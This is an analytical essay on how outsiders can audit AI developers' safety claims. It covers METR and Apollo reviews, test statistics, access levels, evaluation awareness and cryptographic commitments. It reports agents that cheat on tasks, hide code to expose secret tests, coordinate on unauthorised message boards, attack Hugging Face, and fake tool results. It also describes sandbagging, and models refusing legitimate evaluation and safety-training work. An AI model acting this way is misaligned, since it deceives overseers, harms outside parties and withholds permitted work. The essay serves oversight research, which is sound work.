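The DSA's yearly audits suggest that scheduled checks can produce unwelcome findings. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, has rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors two years running. The repeated rating also suggests that an adverse finding alone does not fix much. In another case, TikTok's auditors could not verify whether the company had modified its system during the period they were evaluating, according to an analysis cited by Stravato Emes (2026) in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators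 What They Need to See*.

To compare requests with random selection, suppose developers make 100 safety claims a year and testers have time to check 20. Outsiders have grounds to doubt 20 of the claims, and each of these has a 6% chance of being false. The other 80 each have a 1% chance, so on average two of the 100 claims are false. The test and costs are the same as before.

Testers will catch about one false claim a year if they check the 20 doubted claims, compared with about one every three years if they choose 20 of the 100 at random. Testing on request is therefore three times as productive, provided that outsiders' doubts are this well founded. Yet the 10% rule would block all these requests, because even a doubted claim has only a 9.5% chance of setting off an alarm.

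A reviewer with 20 places to fill could rank the requests without a fixed threshold, giving priority to those where finding a problem would prevent the most harm relative to the cost of the test. The request ranked 21st would have to wait, but the requester could try again when testers had more time or new evidence appeared.

Testing only on request would leave the other 80 claims untested, and in this example those include 40% of the false claims. The reviewer could reserve five of the 20 tests for claims chosen at random. This would lower the expected number of false claims caught each year from about 0.96 to 0.77. That reduction seems acceptable, because every developer would face some chance of a test and regulators would gradually learn how often claims nobody has doubted are false.

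Incidents should take priority over both. After agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody needed to estimate how likely a failure was before asking whether it could happen again. But the law would need to define incidents more broadly than Illinois does.

### What refused requests could show

A regulator could record each request for an AI test, the evidence behind it, the reason for any refusal and how long the decision took. As with DNA requests, counting refusals would not show what the refused tests would have found, so the regulator could also have testers run a random sample of those tests. Under the assumptions of the first example, 200 such tests would catch about three false claims and raise about ten false alarms, and testers would need to do further work to tell them apart. If they confirmed no false claims, the threshold would probably be doing little harm, because that result would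 have only about a 4% chance of occurring if 2% of the claims were false. Several confirmed false claims would show that the threshold was too strict.

The 200 tests would cost 200 units before any follow-up, a fifth of the harm from one undetected false claim. Finding 200 refused requests might take longer. European researchers filed only about 50 requests for internal platform data in the first seven months, so regulators in several countries might have to pool their records. Those records would also leave out anyone the threshold had discouraged from asking. Randomly testing unchallenged claims would give some idea of what those people might have found.

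## Whether outside testers find what developers miss

Nobody has yet sent testers to check a random sample of developers' claims. The available evidence comes from tests that developers allowed, and some of the best documented are by METR and Apollo Research. In these tests, outsiders occasionally caught a mistake the developer had missed. More often, they told the public something the developer already knew, or argued that the developer's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion.

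| What the outsiders examined | Time | What they had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of whether retraining could make gpt-oss dangerous (METR, October 2025) | Before release | A draft paper, descriptions of the training data, transcripts from a different model, a meeting with the researchers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Apollo, February 2026) | Preliminary testing only | A version of the model from before its release |
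| Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, March 2026) | About three weeks | The unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate research (METR, May 2026) | About seven weeks | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up talks with staff, some internal monitoring results |
| Agents used inside four developers (METR, May 2026) | A one-month window | Each company's most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, private information about use and monitoring |
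| GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, June 2026) | Before general release | The final model, a version without safeguards, raw chains of thought, answers to a questionnaire |
| The Hugging Face break-in (METR and Redwood, August 2026) | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine OpenAI researchers |

### Mistakes that developers had missed

The clearest mistake was in a survey. Anthropic wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, but the model had become too good for most of the company's tests to rule this out. So Anthropic relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company wrote in its February 2026 risk report that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

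METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of its employees' answers was wrong. Five employees had at first given answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic had gone back to them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. Anthropic itself supplied the detail that exposed the error, in correspondence, but apparently had not noticed that it contradicted the summary.

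METR had also missed the error. In March, when it knew less about the follow-up conversations, it wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that all five employees had changed their answers.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, but had a more serious objection to the survey's design. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so an estimate of 40% and an estimate of 1% would have been recorded as the same answer. Even 16 honest answers of "<50%" could not show that the risk was very low.

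In its March review, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions, but wrote that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour and might have missed more. Anthropic had reported some of METR's examples of misaligned behaviour, and outsiders had observed others. In METR's own tests, for instance, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic improved its argument in a revised report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, but the model had already been on sale for weeks.

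Outsiders had an earlier opportunity to influence gpt-oss because they reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release. METR made 17 recommendations, limited to changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. One was to run more checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test that mattered because an earlier OpenAI model had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. An early version of the test had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about the fault before METR asked for more checks. The correction made the models look less dangerous, so an outside check can help the developer's case.

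OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's tally comes to eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests met. The sixth was for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Readers could therefore see better test results but could not check whether those results should have put the model in a higher category.

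Outsiders have also stress-tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents and found several new vulnerabilities in each, according to METR's *Updates*.

### What developers knew and the public did not

An outside test can be useful even if it surprises nobody at the company. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

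METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that they could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a priority.

METR tested agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also collected incidents from public reports, its own tests and what the companies told it privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

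Each company already knew about the incidents it disclosed but probably knew much less about its competitors' incidents. Combining the disclosures let METR assess a risk across the industry that no developer could have assessed alone.

The project's terms limited what the public could learn from it. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But a company could withdraw without METR telling anyone if it had not approved the release of any of its private information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the report would not help a customer choose the one with the best safeguards.

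The developer knew about much of the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol as well. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests.

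Because Sol cheated in some runs, METR did not consider any of its estimates of the model's time horizon robust. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved, and had published some of its own findings. In a simulation based on OpenAI employees' real coding tasks, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 of every 400 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR found that misbehaviour had also undermined one of the best-known measures of AI progress, which would have been hard to learn from the rate alone.

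### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in began during ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. An agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program, then retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, which they did not intend.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

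The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked tool results, making it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small experiments, but they are still a problem for auditors, who often rely on a developer's logs. The developer could hand over its logs in good faith without knowing that a model had altered them.

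The outsiders' discoveries are difficult to separate from what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI was running its own investigation, its researchers answered METR's questions, and its final report drew partly on METR's work. About a week after the outsiders started, OpenAI revealed key facts about the incident in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, according to one investigator's account in Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI described how agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and how they went on compromising its own infrastructure after 13 July. Both were outside the scope of METR's investigation.

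The outsiders improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the main message board, including some they already had. They then tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI's own report would not have given readers comparable reason to believe that the company had looked at nearly everything.

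Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its conduct look better than it was. METR did not catch any of them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

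The agreed questions left out much of what someone would need to know to prevent another break-in. The investigators did not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had described a fuller investigation the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

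### When outsiders agreed or could not tell

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR reviewed the report and agreed. It also agreed with the main conclusions of both reports on Opus 4.6, although it thought the evidence Anthropic had presented on automated research was inadequate.

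The three reviews provide little evidence about whether METR would have caught a false claim, although a sceptic could conclude that these skilled outsiders changed little beyond the wording of some documents. We would expect METR to agree with the claims if they were true. If 2% of such claims were false, as in the earlier invented example, there would be about a 94% chance that all three were true.

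METR's agreement was also less independent than it looks. Both of its reviews of Opus 4.6 relied partly on the fact that the public had been using the model for weeks or months without a major incident. A review before release could not have used that evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. It also endorsed a weaker claim than OpenAI's own. METR judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the model below "High", the next level down.

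Apollo Research's results are mixed too. Its *A Science of Scheming* reports finding no substantially higher risk from scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol than in the models Apollo compared them with. But in 2025, Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo's summary leaves open whether Anthropic already knew this.

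Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026), but the model recognised tests so often that the results would have meant little. Anthropic released the model based on other evidence. It had also run its own tests while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, according to its *System Card* (2026). Apollo's refusal was still useful because readers might otherwise have taken the preliminary result as proof that the model was aligned.

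Outside testers can also be too reassuring. On 26 June, METR called it a good sign that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In METR's defence, about 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal model that its evaluation did not cover, and it had warned that pre-release testing could not show whether models were learning to evade monitoring. However, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and METR did not mention the boards in June. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about them by then.

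Sometimes the developer finds its own mistake. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests, according to a blog commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap made the company less confident about the risk from chemical and biological weapons. METR could not have caught the gap when reviewing the previous risk report, because it had not examined the sections on those weapons.

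### Which developers the evidence leaves out

METR lists 22 risk assessments, 19 of them partnerships with developers. Apart from the Frontier Risk Report, all of those partnerships involved only OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Apollo's list of contributions to system cards is similar, with 12 entries for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. These results may show what outsiders can find at two companies that often give them access, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

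The direction of the bias is uncertain. If the companies that invite testers are also the most careful, testers would find more problems at other companies. But they might find fewer at a company that gave them worse access, even if its problems were serious.

Selection can also happen after a test. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of its reports on Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about Sol that depended on non-public information, but neither company did so. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. A company could have left the Frontier Risk Report early without attracting that attention.

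People who are entitled to request a review may not do so. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but had not done so when thezvi commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections of the report, but published those reviews in October and November.

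### An experiment that could answer the question

The Hugging Face investigation came close to being a fair comparison, because OpenAI and METR studied the same event at the same time. But each knew much of what the other was finding. A better experiment would give the same version of a model to the developer's testers and an outside team, and keep the two groups apart. Both would send a list of the faults they found to a third party, such as a government institute, by a fixed date. Each team would then try to reproduce the other's findings, to remove false alarms.

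Comparing the developer's list of faults with the outside testers' list would help to estimate how many faults both teams had missed. Suppose the developer finds 20 faults and the outsiders find 10, with eight on both lists. The outsiders found eight of the developer's 20, or 40%. If their 10 faults are also 40% of all the faults, there are about 25 in total. The teams have found 22 between them, so about three remain. If only two faults were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 100, with 72 still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate would probably be too low here, because both teams would tend to find the obvious faults.

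The experiment would also need a second team of the developer's employees with the same time and access as the outsiders, because almost any extra team would find something new. If the outsiders found six faults that the first team had missed, and the second in-house team found five, most of the benefit would have come from doing more testing. That would weaken the case that outsiders are better at finding faults, though they might still be more willing to publish them.

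Some of the models should contain planted faults, so that the organisers know the right answer. For example, they could train a model to delete files without permission in 1 of every 200 runs, but only in long tasks. If the developer's testers missed this fault and the outsiders found it, nobody could dispute that it was real.

The organisers would have to choose developers at random, from a pool that includes those that have never agreed to outside testing, and publish the results whatever they were. In the EU, the Commission could compel a developer to take part if it had legal grounds for an evaluation. Elsewhere, the experiment would probably have to rely on volunteers, so it could not show whether outsiders find more than in-house testers at companies that refuse to take part.

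## How much access and testing a reliable finding needs

If the planted fault made a model delete files in 1 of every 200 long tasks but never in short ones, a tester who ran 600 long tasks would have about a 95% chance of seeing it, while 600 short tasks would miss it entirely. The reliability of a finding about behaviour depends on how many tests were run and how closely they match the use the claim covers. Some findings also require access to the model's internals.

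### How many runs a claim needs

If a model fails in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at the 95% level, any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. After only 50 such runs, the failure rate could still be almost 6%.

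If the tester sees one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 runs. With two failures it takes about 6,300. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will pass too many bad models.

A test that allows no failures is unfair to honest developers. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is 1 in 5,000. The chance of 3,000 clean runs is only 55%, so the test would fail to support a true claim almost half the time. A fairer plan would be 10,000 runs with up to four failures allowed. This model would then pass about 95% of the time, while a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass only about 3% of the time.

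Showing that a claim is badly wrong takes far fewer test runs than confirming it. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100, a tester has about an 80% chance of seeing at least two failures in 300 runs. A model that met the claimed rate of 1 in 1,000 would have less than a 4% chance of failing that often. A researcher with a small budget could therefore expose the worst claims but could not confirm the accurate ones.

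### Why the runs have to resemble real use

The 3/n limit applies only to the kind of run that the tester sampled. Suppose long tasks make up 2% of real use, and the model takes an unauthorised action in one in ten of them but never in short tasks. Its overall rate is 1 in 500, twice the claimed maximum. A tester who drew 3,000 tasks at random from real use would have only about a 0.25% chance of seeing no failures. But if long tasks made up only 0.2% of the test set, that chance would be about 55%, and a tester who saw no failures would report that the evidence supported the false claim, even though the arithmetic was correct.

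A tester who suspected that the model fails more on long tasks could run 300 of them separately and multiply the failure rate by their 2% share of real use. Usually only the developer knows that share, so the tester needs information as well as access to the model. Charnock and colleagues list non-public information that evaluators could receive, including the size of the developer's own test samples and how much of the relevant range those samples cover.

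Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. If 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and failures depend mainly on the task, the tester has examined only about 30 cases. The limit is then closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

Random sampling is also a poor way to test a claim about attackers. A filter might stop 99.9% of dangerous requests, but an attacker who finds one wording that gets through can use it repeatedly. The tester has to search for such wordings, which is easier with more access.

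### What more access allows

In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google said there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. In 2024, Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and set out what testers lose without deeper access.

A tester who can only send queries can run standard tests and look for failures by trial and error. With white-box access, the tester can also calculate which changes to an input or to the model's internal state would make a failure more likely, and can study the parts of the system separately. Without that access, a tester may not be able to tell whether a refusal to explain how to make a poison comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters because an attacker who gets past the filter has only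 the model's own refusals left to overcome.

Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that, as far as they knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading private models had used black-box access with limited documentation. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators still often had only black-box access, although some could now read the model's reasoning and had more time. They reported that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's later agreement with Goodfire covers such work.

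Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. The lowest would let evaluators query several versions of the model, including one not trained to refuse harmful requests. They could also read the model's reasoning, switch filters on and off, and see basic information about training and safeguards. The middle level would add word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and retraining on the evaluator's own data. The highest would add full access to activations and detailed records of training and internal tests. Evaluators would get at least 20 working days at the lower two levels and longer at the highest.

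The three levels come from published practice, the literature and expert discussions, so they do not measure how much findings improve with more access. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer the middle level, because interfaces and confidentiality agreements can control most of the security risk.

Word probabilities can reduce the number of runs a tester needs. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% probability to a command that deletes a file at one point in a task. A tester who can read that figure learns from one run what would otherwise take thousands of repeats to estimate. Word probabilities help less with the claim used as the running example, because agents can reach an unauthorised action by many routes, and the tester would have to know where to look on each one.

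### Varying access, data and computing power together

When fuller access is expensive or risky to give, more testing might make up for limited access. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by automating the auditor. For each of three tasks, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that produces a finding from what an auditor could see. They then scored the probe on cases that were not in its training data.

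They varied access, data and computing power. Access began with the model's output, then added the numerical scores behind it, and then the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power was the size of the probe. They repeated each combination 64 times and drew contour lines through the combinations that produced equally good audits. If a line connects high access and little data to low access and a lot of data, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

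**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the difference can range from 0 to 1. Across all query budgets, larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

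Access added little because the gap is a difference between averages of outputs, which the auditor can already see. A rate of unauthorised actions is also an average over the model's actions. An auditor checking the 1-in-1,000 claim should therefore usually ask for more runs before asking for activations.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers and measured how well the probe separated manipulated responses from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

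With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. On average, the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More data helped little beyond about 100 queries per model.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer substituted inputs on which the model was similarly confident. When Goyal and colleagues instead substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the auditor could detect the swap almost perfectly from the numerical score alone. The simulated developer also handed over real internal data, though for the wrong input. A real developer might try to forge that data, which would be harder but not impossible.

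**Lies.** The third task used four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. They had answered whether simple statements were true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", sometimes under an instruction to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are the average scores for the largest probe:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities only | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
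|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

For Qwen, access to one hidden layer helped far more than using thirty times as much data. For Gemma, the two helped about equally, and for Mistral, the extra data helped more. A legal standard based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another. Beyond the first hidden layer, each extra layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

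With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new settings, a user asked a dangerous multiple-choice question, and the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. There the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing, but 0.74 on Qwen. For probes with access to hidden layers, more training data slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect an instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for other reasons.

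That result is a reason for caution about using a lie detector to certify that a model is honest. The auditor would have to train the detector on examples of lying, and the lies that matter most may be of a kind nobody has collected.

The experiment has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, so they were very different from a frontier model. The researchers knew every correct answer and used them to train the probes, which a real auditor often could not do. A better method might achieve more with the same resources. Because "computing power" meant only the size of the probe, the results do not show that auditors can manage with a small computing budget. Running thousands of agent tasks would be expensive even if a very simple program could analyse the output.

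### The search for a hidden objective

Human auditors can use access more flexibly than a probe can. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

This supports the 2024 argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, at least when the auditor does not know what to look for. But it was only one game, and the successful team had both the weights and the training data, while the other team had neither. We cannot tell which mattered more, so a law that granted access to only one might not produce the same result.

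### When the model recognises the test

So far I have assumed that a model behaves in a test as it would anywhere else. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that a situation is a test, threatens this assumption. A model might behave unusually well in a test, which would make the 1-in-1,000 claim look true when it is false. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and so hide a dangerous ability that would have led the developer to add safeguards. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily do either. Some models mention that they may be in a test and then carry on with the task.

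Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5) would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the model to be changed was the assistant itself. Another AI model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands.

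The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people who reviewed a sample judged every case in it a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example on the grounds that a model should not take part in its own training.

To make the simulation convincing, the team copied the tools and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They took real tasks from the institute's use of Claude Code, reran them in the simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated version. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were still much easier to recognise, because the tasks were more sensitive and the stakes higher than in ordinary work.

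Souly and colleagues also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test unprompted. Sonnet 4.5 did this in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect one.

Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 but was slightly better at identifying them when asked, by two to three percentage points in some settings. Counting mentions can therefore understate how well a model recognises tests.

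Auditors may also struggle to get AI models to help them build realistic tests. One researcher asked Claude Code to help edit transcripts so that a model being tested would report that it was in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher wrote an explanation of why the work mattered, and an early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

The problem persists in newer models: Apollo had difficulty testing both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Neither case shows how the models would have behaved if they had suspected nothing.

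### What an auditor can still conclude

A failed test is informative even if the model may have suspected it was being tested. If the model deletes files without permission, for example, the developer still has a problem to explain. The main exception is a model that breaks the rules because it thinks nothing real is at stake, so the auditor should check its reasoning before assuming it would do the same elsewhere.

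Clean runs are weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and it recognises 36% of them, roughly the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested. Only the other 64% of runs provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so supporting the 1-in-1,000 claim would take about 4,700 clean runs instead of 3,000. If the model recognised 90% of tests, it would take 30,000, and at 100% no number would be enough. The auditor will not know the true percentage, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The recognised runs may also be the high-stakes ones, in which failures matter most.

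Souly and colleagues offer a partial answer to this. If the task itself makes a model suspicious, the same task should make it suspicious in real use too, so the test would still be a fair guide to behaviour on that task. The argument is weaker when the model recognises the test from something artificial in the environment, because that clue would be missing in real use.

For claims about ordinary behaviour, the best solution is to examine real use. An auditor could draw 3,000 sessions at random from the developer's records and look for unauthorised actions. Because these sessions would be real use, the model would have no test to recognise. The reviewers would have to be good at spotting failures. If they caught only 80% of failures, they would need 3,750 sessions without a detected failure instead of 3,000. They would also need to protect users' privacy and check that the model had not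 falsified its tool results, as some agents did during the Hugging Face break-in. The auditor could not do any of this until someone had used the model, though a developer's staff often use it before customers do.

Records of ordinary use are much less helpful for claims about dangerous abilities, because few users will have tried to build a weapon. Auditors can instead retrain the model to see whether its performance improves, or look for internal signs that it is holding back, which is known as sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been the most useful for finding possible sandbagging in openly available models. If performance jumps after a little retraining, the first result was too low. If it doesn't, the auditor has stronger but still inconclusive evidence that the ability is absent.

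### What a law would have to guarantee

The access that a law guarantees should depend on the claim.

| Claim | Access needed for a serious test | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely does something in ordinary use | Thousands of runs on the version in use, information about real tasks, and a random sample of real sessions | Reviewers may miss failures, or use may change |
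| The model treats two groups alike | Many queries and their outputs | The developer may supply false answers |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without safeguards, retraining, and at least 20 working days | The model may still hide the ability |
| The safeguards stop misuse | Filters that the tester can switch on and off, their response to each request, and known weaknesses | Attackers may try something new |
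| The model has no hidden aims and does not deceive its developer | Its reasoning, activations, retraining and training data | It may recognise the tests, or deceive in a way that the auditor's methods miss |

A law should name each kind of access the auditor gets, because the usual labels have no settled meaning for either retraining or chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues class some retraining as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues treat it as requiring something close to white-box access. A developer could comply with a right to "grey-box access" and still refuse to let anyone retrain the model.

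By this standard, the Illinois Act does not guarantee a serious test of even the first claim, because auditors have no express right to run the model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act could support all five kinds of test, but an evaluator's access would depend on what the Commission asked for.

A law should let the number of runs vary between audits. It could require a developer to allow enough runs to test the failure rate it chose to publish. A developer that claimed fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs would have to allow at least 3,000 runs, and one that claimed fewer than 1 in 100,000 would have to allow at least 300,000. If that was too expensive, the developer could publish a weaker claim.

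## How a safety claim can be checked without handing over the model

Three thousand clean test runs prove little if the developer runs them on a better-behaved model than the one it sells. An auditor with a copy of the weights could rule that out, but developers guard their weights closely because anyone who copied them would have the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

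Cryptography and specially built chips can allow an auditor to check a safety claim without the developer handing over the model. The developer and the auditor each send their secrets to a sealed computer, which runs the test and signs the result. In August 2026, Google let two outside organisations test one of its models in roughly this way.

### Fixing the claim, the model and the tasks

Nobody could test the running claim as the developer worded it, because "realistic" and "unauthorised" leave too much room for argument. A testable claim would specify the model version, its instructions and tools, the pool of tasks the auditor draws from, the forbidden actions and how they are detected. It would also set the pass mark in advance, such as no more than four failures in 10,000 runs. Neither side could then change the rules after seeing the results. Readers would still have to trust whoever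 chose the task pool, although they could object to the pool if it was public.

Next, the developer commits to a model by running the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash, and publishing the hash. Changing a single weight would give a different hash, and there is no known practical way to find a second file that gives the same one. If the developer brings a different file to the test, its hash will not match the published one. The commitment should also cover the model's standing instructions, filters and tools, because changing any of these can change how an agent behaves.

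A developer can still cheat by committing to many models and publishing the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta, which ran the tests before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants each misbehaved in 1 of 700 runs, each would have about a 1.4% chance of completing 3,000 runs without misbehaving, but the chance that at least one would do so is about 31%. The remedy is to register every audit publicly when it starts, so that readers can see the failures too.

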